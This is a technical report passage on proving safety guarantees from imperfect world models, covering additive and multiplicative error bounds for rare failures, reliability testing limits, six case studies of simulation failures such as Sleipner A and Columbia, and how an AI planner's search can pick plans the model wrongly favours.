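A guarantee holds if the safety margin, the distance from the predicted behaviour to the nearest unsafe behaviour, is larger than the error bound. The earlier tank proofs needed a margin on only one side, but water that has to stay between 60 and 65 °C needs one on both. With an error bound of 1 degree, the controller has to keep the predicted temperature between 61 and 64 °C, and with a bound of 2 degrees, between 62 and 63 °C. With a bound of 2.5 degrees, no predicted temperature has a large enough margin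 on both sides, so the proof fails for every controller.

An error of 1 degree is trivial for a tank that only has to stay below boiling, but too large for an incubator that must stay within half a degree of 37 °C.

In an expanding system, a larger margin extends the guarantee only slightly. With the earlier numbers (*L* = 1.1 and a one-step error of 0.001), doubling the margin from 1 to 2 extends it from 48 steps to 55.

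### One in a billion per flight hour

Gusts and component failures have no firm upper limit, so engineers limit the probability of an accident instead. Aviation has the best-known targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each class. The last column of the table divides that probability by 36,000, the number of steps a controller takes in an hour at ten steps a second.

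| Class of failure | Possible effects | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | Share of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Dalrymple and colleagues extend guarantees from the model to the real world with a rule that treats every step at which the model is wrong as a possible disaster. Under that rule, a claim about catastrophic failure requires the model to be wrong at most 3 times in 10¹⁴ steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a probability near 1 by up to about 10⁻¹⁶, so a few hundred roundings of that size in the same direction would use up the allowance.

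The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each type of failure is reasonable. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it as a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, divided among roughly 100 failures that could each destroy a large aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

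### Why additive bounds fail for rare events

Suppose an engineer proves that, in the world model, a vehicle has a 10⁻⁹ chance of a fatal crash in any hour. A second proof shows that the total variation distance between the model and reality over that hour is at most 10⁻⁴. By definition, the true probability of a crash could then be up to 10⁻⁴ higher than the modelled one. Together, the two proofs guarantee only that the chance of a fatal crash is at most about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 100,000 times the modelled figure.

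At a rate of 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per hour of driving, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would have one fatal crash about every three years. At 10⁻⁴ per hour, they would have a hundred a day.

Nobody can improve on this bound without more information about the error. A real car might behave exactly like the model except that in one hour out of 10,000 its steering locks and it crashes. The distance between model and reality would be about 10⁻⁴, and the entire difference would be additional crashes.

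Relative entropy has the same weakness. For the molecule held by stiff springs, the relative entropy was at most 0.0025, which limited the error in any probability to 3.5 percentage points. The same inequality would give a limit of 10⁻⁹ only if the relative entropy were at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. A sharper inequality takes account of how rare the event is in the model. With a relative entropy of 0.0025, it limits the true probability of an event with a modelled probability of 10⁻⁹ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is 160 times smaller than 3.5 percentage points but still far above the target.

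### Multiplicative bounds

A multiplicative bound limits the ratio of the true probability to the modelled one, rather than their difference. If no outcome is more than twice as likely in reality as in the model, a crash with a modelled probability of 10⁻⁹ has a true probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Such ratios multiply from step to step. An hour has 36,000 steps, so to keep the total factor below 2, the ratio at each step can be up to 1.000019. This is an error of about 0.002 per cent per step, which is demanding but about 700 million times the additive allowance.

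A single outcome with a large ratio can spoil this bound, so mathematicians also use Rényi divergences, which average the ratio over all outcomes. In the simplest version, of order 2, *R* is the ratio of true to modelled probability, averaged over what really happens. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. For order α:

true probability ≤ (*R* × modelled probability)^((α − 1)/α)

If *R* is 1.1 and the modelled probability is 10⁻⁹, the order 2 bound guarantees only that the true probability is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. The order 10 bound lowers this limit to 9 × 10⁻⁹, and a bound on the largest ratio lowers it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) develops this method of using a working model to bound the true probability of a rare event. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) finds that Rényi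 bounds are generally tighter for sufficiently rare events, and relative-entropy bounds for typical ones. It suggests computing both and using the smaller.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, studied how much the probability of a rare event changes when a model parameter is slightly wrong. The standard bound on the relative change scales as one over the square root of the event's probability, so for an event with probability 10⁻⁹ it includes a factor of about 32,000. They call this bound "rather useless" and derive one that depends on the logarithm of the probability.

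Suppose, for example, that gust speeds follow a bell curve and that a drone fails in gusts above a certain speed, which occur with probability 10⁻⁹. If the engineer has the average speed slightly wrong, the standard bound on the relative change in that probability is 32,000 per standard deviation of error. The bound from Dupuis and colleagues is 6.4, and the true figure is 6.2. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation raises the probability to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. An additive bound would allow a failure probability of 4 per cent, because the total variation distance between the assumed and true bell curves is 0.04.

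This good result depends on knowing that the gusts follow a bell curve and that only the average is wrong. If the spread is 10 per cent larger than the engineer thinks, the fatal gust is 25 times as likely as the engineer estimates. This ratio grows without limit for stronger gusts, so no single factor bounds the error for every gust. Evidence about the extremes is also the hardest to collect, because extreme events are rare.

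The bound is infinite if a model rules out something that can happen. Coarse models that predict one exact temperature do this, as does a model of a drone's surroundings that leaves out birds that could hit the drone.

Multiplicative bounds work well in cryptography, and *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026) notes that researchers often use them there. A cryptographer typically compares an ideal source of random numbers with a program that imitates it. People designed both, so the cryptographer can calculate the ratio of the two probabilities for every outcome. Nobody can calculate that ratio for a wing in turbulent air, because nobody can write down the true distribution.

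### What an error in an energy barrier does

Chemical reactions, and many kinds of material failure, happen when atoms cross an energy barrier. The rate is roughly proportional to e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier, *T* is the temperature and *R* is the gas constant. At 25 °C, *RT* is 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 160-fold. To predict the rate within a factor of 2, a model must predict the barrier within 0.4 kcal/mol.

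The best fast models of molecules are neural networks trained to predict the energy of any arrangement of atoms. *DPA4* (2026) compares several on OMol25, a large and chemically varied benchmark. The largest DPA4 model has a mean error in total energy of 0.92 kcal/mol, the older UMA-M-1.1 has 1.14, and GemNet-OC has the lowest at 0.78. A barrier is the difference between two energies, so their errors may partly cancel or add up.

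Accuracy also depends on the kind of barrier. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports mean errors well below 1 kcal/mol for the barriers to twisting a molecule around a bond. Reaction barriers are harder to predict because bonds break and form, and the same paper notes that one common class of quantum-mechanical approximations is often inaccurate for them.

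The networks also inherit the errors of their training data. According to *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025), the OMol25 dataset contains over 101 million quantum-mechanical calculations. These calculations use density functional theory, which is an approximation, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would still be as wrong about real molecules as the theory is.

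None of these figures is a bound. A method with a mean error of 0.9 kcal/mol could still be off by 10 kcal/mol for the one reaction that matters. A proven worst-case error would be useful even if it were fairly large, because the reaction rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so a modest increase in the barrier lowers the rate as much as an error of the same size could raise it. Suppose a sensor fails when one particular bond breaks, and the target is a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour at room temperature. By the standard rate formula, this requires a barrier of about 34.6 kcal/mol. If the error were proven to be at most 3 kcal/mol, the designer could meet the target by choosing a bond with a predicted barrier of 37.6 kcal/mol.

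This plan would fail if the designer overlooked a pathway. If the bond can also break by a route with a barrier of 25 kcal/mol, the failure rate is about 1 per cent an hour, however accurately the designer calculated the first barrier. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested how well such networks help a computer find the top of the barrier in 29 reactions. The most reliable network succeeded in 28 and the least reliable in 24. Those reactions were already known, but a safety proof would have to rule out every pathway nobody has thought of.

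### Why testing can't close the gap

Someone who can't prove a bound might hope to measure the failure rate instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how long this would take. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the tester starts with no opinion about it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is then:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

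When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A tester who wants even odds that a system will run another billion hours without failure must therefore first run it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years, with no failures or design changes in that time.

A tester with a strong prior opinion needs less testing time, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. To justify a typical lifetime of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the tester must essentially have believed in that lifetime from the start.

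Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief. A good record helps only modestly. If a development method has worked in ten projects out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it fails in the eleventh is still one in twelve. Several teams can write separate versions of a program so that one works when another fails, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Formal proofs cover only a description of the product, which may differ from the product itself. Mechanical engineers allow for such differences with a design margin, such as extra thickness in a beam, but software often has no comparable quantity to increase.

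*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, accepts that statistical testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Computers have since become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of test hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held, because the results can be trusted only as far as the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. With a world model, the results can be trusted only as far as the model, and a billion simulated hours provide no evidence that the model is right.

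Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that they would now put more emphasis on confidence. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a proof rests on a false assumption, the claimed probability of failure can't be lower than about one in a thousand, unless a separate argument shows that the system would probably stay safe anyway. This is the same additive bound, with doubt about the proof replacing the distance between models. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what people can establish, since it depends on the system and the evidence.

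Aircraft makers meet the 10⁻⁹ target without a billion hours of testing because they don't rely on any one part. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If two independent parts each have a 3 × 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is about 10⁻⁹. Each part would fail about once in 30,000 hours, which is a feasible amount of testing. But the FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two safety systems designed with the same world model could both fail because of the same modelling error, so nobody could simply multiply their failure probabilities.

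Aviation also gives no precedent for proving to one part in a billion that a complex design is free of errors. For design mistakes in complex systems, the FAA accepts disciplined development and checking without requiring a probability. It adds that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

### Rough approximations or narrow proofs?

In 2024 a critic of guaranteed safe AI argued that nobody would get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he said, people would get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. One of his examples was the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers had formally verified part of its landing computer, but the proof covered the computer's logic, not the parachute or the Martian air. He also argued that the most serious threats, such as a new virus,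 depend on human bodies, which nobody can simulate.

Defenders replied that a useful specification can be much narrower. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will not make certain known pathogens, and that proof would not require predicting disease.

If the only available bound is additive, the critic is right that a guarantee holds only for "short periods". Even if a model were wrong once in a billion steps, a controller acting ten times a second would use up a risk allowance of 10⁻⁴ in under three hours, and an allowance of 10⁻⁹ in one step. But some guarantees last longer. The error in the stirred tank's predicted average never exceeds 1 degree, so a margin of 2 degrees is enough for as long as the stirrer runs.

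The synthesiser's specification is narrow enough that a crude upper limit on the chemistry's error rate can be enough for a guarantee, without an accurate model of the chemistry. The check on each order is a computation, so it can match the specification exactly. The chemistry is less reliable, but a margin can cover its errors. Suppose the machine refuses any order that differs from a listed sequence in fewer than 20 places, and that its only errors are wrong letters. If each particular wrong letter has at most a one in a thousand chance of appearing at a given place, independently of the others, an accepted order turns into a given listed sequence with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁰ per molecule.

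That proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or two harmless pieces that a customer joins later. It also assumes that the machine matches its description, which the critic thought would be very hard to confirm. If one machine in 10,000 leaves the factory with a fault that disables the check, the guarantee for a random machine is no better than 10⁻⁴.

Relaxing a target from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour allows an additive error 100,000 times as large. It also cuts the failure-free testing needed from a billion hours to about 10,000, which a hundred machines could complete in just over four days. The critic thought weaker guarantees would be of little interest against the worst threats, and that a proof with 50 per cent confidence would probably need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100 per cent. The second claim may be true if any bound requires a simulated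 human body, but it isn't true of failures that people can count.

The value of the weaker guarantee depends on the risk it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons have a high enough failure rate that a moderately dependable robot would often make patients safer. A synthesiser that could release a pandemic virus needs a much stricter target, because one failure could kill millions of people.

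## What do documented simulation failures show?

Investigators have traced several expensive or embarrassing failures to particular links between models. The six cases in this section range from a sunken gas platform to climate models that overestimate the rate of warming. In some, engineers could have bounded the error with methods they already had, while in others no analysis of the model could have revealed it.

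### A mesh that was too coarse

On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the floating concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform deeper into a Norwegian fjord, so that they could float the deck over it, when a wall inside the base gave way. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

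The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells with small triangular gaps between them. The gaps were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand its full pressure. The designers had calculated the stresses with finite element analysis, which divides a structure into a mesh of small blocks and solves the equations approximately in each one. Shear stress pushes neighbouring parts of a wall to slide past each other. According to an account of the investigation by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the computed shear stress was 47 per cent too low, so the true stress was nearly twice what the designers thought.

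The internal forces in a real wall balance the water pressure everywhere, but the stresses computed in this kind of finite element calculation balance it only approximately. NAFEMS, an engineering analysis association, explains this in an exercise based on the accident. Engineers normally reduce the imbalance by making the mesh finer.

They can also check the result by hand. Suppose a wall spans 4 metres between its supports (an invented width) at a water depth of 65 metres. The water pushes on each metre of the wall's height with a force of about 2,600 kilonewtons, and by symmetry each end must carry half, or 1,300 kilonewtons. If the computer gives only 690 at each end, something is wrong.

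Proven bounds for this kind of error had also existed since 1947, when William Prager and John Synge showed how to bound the error of an approximate solution for an elastic material. Practical error estimates for finite elements followed in the 1970s. Most of these bounds and estimates covered the overall error rather than the error in the stress at one spot, but the hand calculation does not depend on them.

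A bound on the mesh error would have covered only one of the two errors that led to the failure. The other was in the wall's shear strength, which the Norwegian concrete code greatly overestimated. Collins and colleagues report that the code's method predicted the wall would fail at 120 metres of water. The wall needed to hold at 70 metres, or 105 with the usual safety factor of 1.5, and it failed at about 65. Both errors made the wall look safer than it was, so the design software never marked it as a critical location for engineers to check by hand.

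After the accident, researchers at the University of Toronto analysed the wall with a more realistic model of reinforced concrete, and their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. The builder also confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

The base had to float, so the designers couldn't make every wall much thicker. They trusted their calculations enough to specify outer walls of 490 millimetres instead of 500. A little more steel in the right place would have saved the platform. Extending the reinforcing loops further up the wall, or lengthening some bars by half a metre, would have let it withstand about 20 metres more water. For the replacement, engineers returned to hand calculations from the slide-rule era, and most of it was built before the new computer results were ready. Ivar Holand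 (1997), writing for SINTEF, wanted commercial software to warn users when errors were likely.

### A rocket in thicker air

NASA built the X-43A, a small unpiloted aircraft, to test an engine at more than five times the speed of sound. To reach that speed, it rode on a booster adapted from the Pegasus satellite launcher, which a B-52 bomber carried into the air. Because of weight limits on the B-52, planners had to choose a lower flight path than Pegasus normally follows. Near the speed of sound, the dynamic pressure, which determines how hard the air pushes on the fins, was therefore more than twice the usual level.

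On its first flight, on 2 June 2001, the vehicle began rolling from side to side about 11.5 seconds after release, and each swing was larger than the last. The rudder motor stalled, the fins broke off, and safety officers destroyed what was left.

An autopilot corrects a roll by moving the fins. If it reacts too strongly, the vehicle overshoots, which calls for an even larger correction in the other direction. The gain margin is the factor by which the reaction could grow before this happens. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) gives these figures in decibels:

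| | Gain margin in roll | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the flight | 8 dB | 2.5 |
| Requirement | 6 dB | 2.0 |
| Prediction with corrected models | Less than 2 dB | Less than 1.26 |

Engineers had underestimated how much the fin mechanism would give under load, made a mistake in transferring wind-tunnel data to the model, and left out changes that the heat shielding made to the vehicle's shape. With these errors corrected, the model still predicted a stable vehicle. The board could reproduce the accident only by accounting for all the errors together and also varying the uncertain parameters.

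The real vehicle was unstable, so the predicted margin was wrong by more than a factor of 2.5. With the same modelling errors, a design that barely met the requirement would also have failed.

Control engineers already had methods for checking stability over a range of parameter values, and the board listed insufficient variation of parameters among the major contributors to the failure. Testing a wider range would probably have exposed the danger, but it would not have proven a bound. Engineers can't derive the right range for a data-entry mistake they don't know about, so they can only add a general allowance.

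NASA flew the X-43A again in March 2004, after removing some propellant from the booster so that the B-52 could release it at a higher altitude. The thinner air there was closer to Pegasus's usual flight conditions, and the flight succeeded.

### A formula for small debris

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. To estimate the damage, engineers at Boeing turned to Crater, a formula that NASA's contractors had adapted from Apollo-era work on tiny meteoroids. It predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

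*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × ρ^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) × *τ*^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth, and *L*, *d* and ρ are the debris's length, diameter and density. *V* is the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *τ* are the tile's strength and density. The exponents and the leading constant come from fitting test results, so the formula is a closure for everything that happens inside the tile.

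The tests had used debris of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the engineers applied the formula to a piece of 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. A piece of the same shape with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as large in each dimension, and the formula predicts that it makes a hole 7.4 times as deep. Nobody had tested whether damage scales this way.

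For the tiles, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this result because Crater did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because it had predicted more damage than occurred in the tests with small debris. In slides prepared during the mission, Boeing (2003) repeated the second reason, describing the program as "designed to be conservative".

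Crater's conservatism had been observed in tests but not proven, as it would be for a sound abstraction, so it gave no assurance about debris hundreds of times larger than the pieces tested.

The foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. For those panels, the engineers used a similar formula calibrated with ice. According to this formula, ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the foam's possible paths met a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it wouldn't break through. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in a panel, and *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven astronauts. In a test after the accident, a similar piece of foam tore a hole about 40 centimetres across in a real panel.

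The size of Crater's error is unknown because the foam missed the tiles that the engineers used Crater to assess. No error bound existed for such large debris. But a simple check of the formula's domain of validity would have shown that the input was out of range, since the limit for diameter was 2 inches and the engineers entered 6. The board notes that more detailed impact programs existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because comparing them with test data would have taken too long.

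That check would have shown only that nobody knew how bad the damage was. NASA needed photographs of the wing to find out, and the engineers wanted them but never got them.

### Proteins that stick together

Martini is a popular coarse model of biological molecules. It replaces each group of two to four non-hydrogen atoms with a single bead, and a table sets how strongly each pair of bead types attracts each other. Its developers chose those strengths mainly to reproduce how small molecules divide between water and oil. According to Javanainen, Martinez-Seara and Vattulainen (2017) in *Excessive aggregation of membrane proteins in the Martini model*, the developers did not check the overall attraction between whole proteins against experiments.

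Biologists used the model to study how membrane proteins, including some drug targets, form groups. In many of these simulations, the proteins clumped together and never separated. Javanainen and colleagues calculated the binding energy for two pairs of protein segments and compared it with published measurements.

| Protein segment | Measured binding energy (kJ/mol) | Standard Martini | Martini with attractions reduced by 10% |
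|---|---|---|---|
| EphA1 | 15.4 | 29.9 | 15.2 |
| ErbB1 | 10.5 | 39.5 | 15.3 |

At the temperature of the simulations, each extra 5.8 kJ/mol favours pairs over separate proteins by another factor of ten. The model therefore exaggerated the tendency to pair about 300-fold for EphA1 and 100,000-fold for ErbB1. Experiments indicate that ErbB1 segments form only pairs, but in the standard model eight of them eventually merged into one clump.

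The last column shows how sensitive the upper layer is. The 10 per cent reduction lowers the strongest attraction between two beads by only 0.36 kJ/mol, from 5.6 to 5.24. Two proteins touch at many beads, so in ErbB1 these small changes together lowered the binding energy by 24 kJ/mol.

But the reduction corrected only the energies. Javanainen and colleagues also let five other pairs form freely, in ten simulations each, and compared the resulting shapes with measured structures. With or without the reduction, the shapes in every simulation differed from the measured structures by more than they considered reasonable. Other researchers had found that proteins dissolved in water needed a 60 per cent reduction, so no single factor works for both kinds of protein.

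The measurements have their own uncertainty. For another membrane protein, glycophorin A, one technique gives a binding energy of 13 to 17 kJ/mol and another gives 50.6. Martini's values of 26 to 40 lie between them, so it isn't clear whether the model is wrong there.

The developers' thorough revision, *Martini 3* (2021), balanced attractions better but didn't end the problem. Thomasen, Pesce and colleagues (2022) found that flexible proteins were still too compact, and that strengthening the attraction between protein and water by about 10 per cent brought them closer to X-ray data. Weakening the attraction between proteins also helps, but the two corrections have different effects near membranes, according to *Rescaling protein-protein interactions improves Martini 3 for flexible proteins in solution*. The revision may have overcorrected in one case. *Wild-Type α-Synuclein Structure and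 Aggregation* reports that a short peptide showed no tendency to clump in Martini 3, although all-atom simulations had found a binding energy of about 15 kJ/mol. In *Martini3-IDP* (2025), Wang, Brasnett and colleagues instead refitted the forces that hold each flexible protein together.

A comparison with binding experiments revealed the clumping in Martini simulations, but only after many groups had published simulations. Martini had no error bound that could have revealed it. Checking the inputs would not have revealed it either, because these were ordinary proteins at ordinary temperatures. The users had left the model's domain of validity by computing a quantity that nobody had tested.

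### Hot air on the first shuttle flight

When the space shuttle first returned from orbit, in April 1981, its nose tended to pitch up more than engineers had predicted. The body flap, a large panel under the engines, had to deflect about twice as far as expected to hold the right angle. The flap had enough travel to do this, and the crew landed safely.

Before the flight, engineers relied heavily on wind tunnels, where the air stays fairly cool. Around a returning spacecraft, the air becomes so hot that its molecules vibrate strongly and break apart. This absorbs energy and changes how the pressure varies along the vehicle. The pressure under the rear of the shuttle was lower than in the wind tunnel tests, so the air lifted the tail less and the nose rose.

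It took years to establish this. *Hypersonic Mach Number and Real Gas Effects on Space Shuttle Orbiter Aerodynamics* (Maus, Griffith and colleagues, 1984) examined two possible causes: the changes in hot air and the high Mach number itself (the ratio of the shuttle's speed to the speed of sound). *Experimental and computational analysis of Shuttle Orbiter hypersonic trim anomaly* later separated these effects from those of viscosity and put the error at about 0.03 in the pitching-moment coefficient, which measures how strongly the air turns a vehicle's nose up or down. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) attributed the error to chemistry that the tunnels did not reproduce. Its simulations included that chemistry and predicted the flap's deflection to within 10 per cent.

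A bound on numerical error would not have helped, because even a perfect solution to the equations for cool air would have given the wrong flap angle. A comparison with a finer model could have revealed the problem, since chemists already knew that air molecules break apart when hot, but in the 1970s nobody could accurately simulate this around a whole shuttle. The shuttle could compensate for the error because its flap had spare travel.

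### Clouds in climate models

Research centres around the world run the same experiments with their climate models so they can compare the results. The sixth round, CMIP6, supplied the models for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). One standard result is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues compared 27 of the new climate models. The models' climate sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and ten were above 4.5 °C, which had long been the top of the likely range. The highest in the previous round had been 4.7 °C. The team traced the increase mainly to low clouds outside the tropics. Warming thinned these clouds or reduced their extent more in the new models than in the previous ones, so the clouds reflected less sunlight, which caused further warming.

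A climate model's grid cells are often about 100 kilometres wide, far larger than a cloud, so modellers have to approximate the droplets, ice crystals and air currents inside each cell with a closure. Researchers tune these closures to today's clouds, and several closures can match today's clouds about equally well yet respond differently to warming.

Past climates are another test of climate models. CESM2, an American model with a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, simulated the last ice age as more than 11 °C colder than the preindustrial climate, while evidence from sediments and ice suggests it was about 6 °C colder. In 2022 Jiang Zhu and colleagues found that removing an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals in clouds and using shorter time steps for the cloud calculations eliminated most of the excess cooling. These changes also lowered the model's sensitivity to about 4 °C.

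Some of CESM2's error was therefore numerical, and a test with shorter time steps could have found that part earlier. But no known method could have bounded the cloud closure's error in CESM2 or the other models.

The IPCC estimated the range of possible warming from studies of individual processes, the temperature record since the 19th century and evidence about ancient climates, rather than from the spread of the models. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. For the first time, it also used observed warming to adjust the models' projections for this century.

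These ranges are expert judgements about probability, so they don't prove that the hottest models are wrong. They limited the damage only for people who used them. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned that many researchers were still averaging all the models, including the hot ones, in studies of future harm. Even an error that overstates warming can do harm, because it can mislead a city about which defences to build first.

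### Would a bound have caught them?

The table groups the six cases by their main cause.

| Case | Link that failed | Size of the error | Could people have caught it with methods they had? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipner A | From an elastic wall to a mesh | Shear 47% too low | Yes, with a finer mesh or a hand calculation | Numerical error |
| X-43A | From airflow and fin mechanics to a control model | Margin too high by a factor of more than 2.5 | Probably, by varying the parameters more | Outside the domain of validity |
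| *Columbia* | From impact physics to a fitted formula | Unknown | A range check would have given a warning | Outside the domain of validity |
| Martini | From atoms to beads | Binding energy two to four times too high | Yes, by comparing it with binding experiments | Outside the domain of validity |
| First shuttle flight | From hot, reacting air to cool air | Flap deflection half of what was needed | Not with a bound on the cool-air model | Missing physics |
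| CMIP6 | From clouds to a closure | Sensitivity up to 5.6 °C, against a best estimate of 3 °C | Only in part, by testing past climates and time steps | Missing physics |

One failure was mainly numerical, three came from using a model outside its domain of validity, and two came from physics that the model left out or replaced with a guess. Some of these labels are debatable. The X-43A's model also left out a change in the vehicle's shape, and one could say that a cloud closure tuned to today's climate is outside its domain in a warmer one. But however one sorts them, Sleipner's mesh error is the only main cause for which standard mathematics offered a proven bound. (Ghost forces between atoms and metal are also errors of the calculation.)

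The certified error bounds for partial differential equations that ARIA asks about would have exposed the mesh error, but they would not have addressed the optimistic concrete code or prevented the other five failures.

Assume-guarantee contracts might have helped in the three cases where people used a model outside its domain of validity. If Crater's contract had formally assumed debris at most 2 inches wide, its guarantee would have lapsed as soon as someone entered 6 inches, and nobody could have relied on its conservatism. The X-43A contract would have needed an assumption about dynamic pressure. For Martini, the contract would have had to list the outputs the model could predict reliably, because the inputs were not unusual. Each contract would have removed a false assurance, but engineers or biologists would still have needed another way to get the answer.

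Missing physics is harder to guard against, because a contract can only list assumptions that someone has thought of. Aerodynamicists knew that hot air reacts chemically, so they could have listed "the air doesn't react" as an assumption and seen that the shuttle would violate it. They would then have needed a bound on the effect, which they couldn't calculate at the time.

The pessimistic assumption that errors never cancel would have been about right for the Sleipner and X-43A accidents. Sleipner's designers underestimated the stress and overestimated the strength, and the X-43A failed only because several errors combined.

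### The failures nobody sees

These six cases can't show how often each kind of error occurs. They are known because they failed visibly and someone then spent months or years finding out why. The X-43A board examined 613 possible faults and found that 11 had contributed directly to the failure.

Numerical errors are probably rarer among famous failures than in everyday work. An engineer who refines a mesh and sees the computed stress double will correct the design, leaving no failure to investigate. Errors from missing physics are more likely to survive until the real system is in use and become famous. The table lists only one numerical failure, but people may have caught thousands of other numerical errors in time.

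Many wrong models never cause a visible failure. The X-43A board found errors in models that engineers had inherited from Pegasus, which had reached orbit many times. Sleipner's designers used software developed for earlier platforms that had stayed afloat. The American concrete code had the same optimistic shear rules as the Norwegian one, and Collins and colleagues note that they were still in force in 2000. In each case, a margin or a milder environment had hidden the error.

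Success can make people trust a model more than they should. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and managers took their safe return as evidence that foam was harmless.

A list of failures is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out successes. Engineers design many bridges, engines and aircraft with models that have no proven error bound, and nearly all of them work. The list therefore can't show that such models are usually dangerous. Also, none of the six cases involved an optimiser or an attacker searching for the model's mistakes.

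People could also recognise each of these errors because they could compare the model with evidence such as a sunken platform, a flap position, a binding experiment or an ice age. Where nobody can measure the outcome, a model could be just as wrong without anyone noticing.

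## What changes when an optimiser acts on the model?

An AI system that plans with a world model can accidentally search for the model's mistakes. Its planner tries many plans in the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its result, so a model that is accurate for typical plans may be badly wrong about the one chosen.

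### The best-looking plan

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose a drone can choose among a million routes that all pass a building at the same distance. The model estimates each distance with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Because the true distances are equal, the route that looks safest is the one whose distance the model overestimates most. The largest of a million such errors averages about 4.9 standard deviations, so this route passes, on average, about 49 centimetres closer to the building than the model predicts. A margin of 30 centimetres would cover the error on all but one in 740 randomly chosen routes, but it would almost never cover the error on the route the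 planner picks.

| Equally good plans compared | Average overstatement of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

Real plans differ in quality, so searching also finds better ones. Half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is real if the plans' true values vary as widely as the errors, but only a fifth is real if the errors vary twice as widely as the true values.

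Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones are rare. Suppose instead that the model is exact for all but one route in 100,000, and overstates the clearance of that one by 100 metres. The average error is a millimetre. An engineer who tests 1,000 random routes has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A planner that compares a million routes will almost certainly encounter some faulty ones, and it will choose one of them because their overstated clearance makes them look best.

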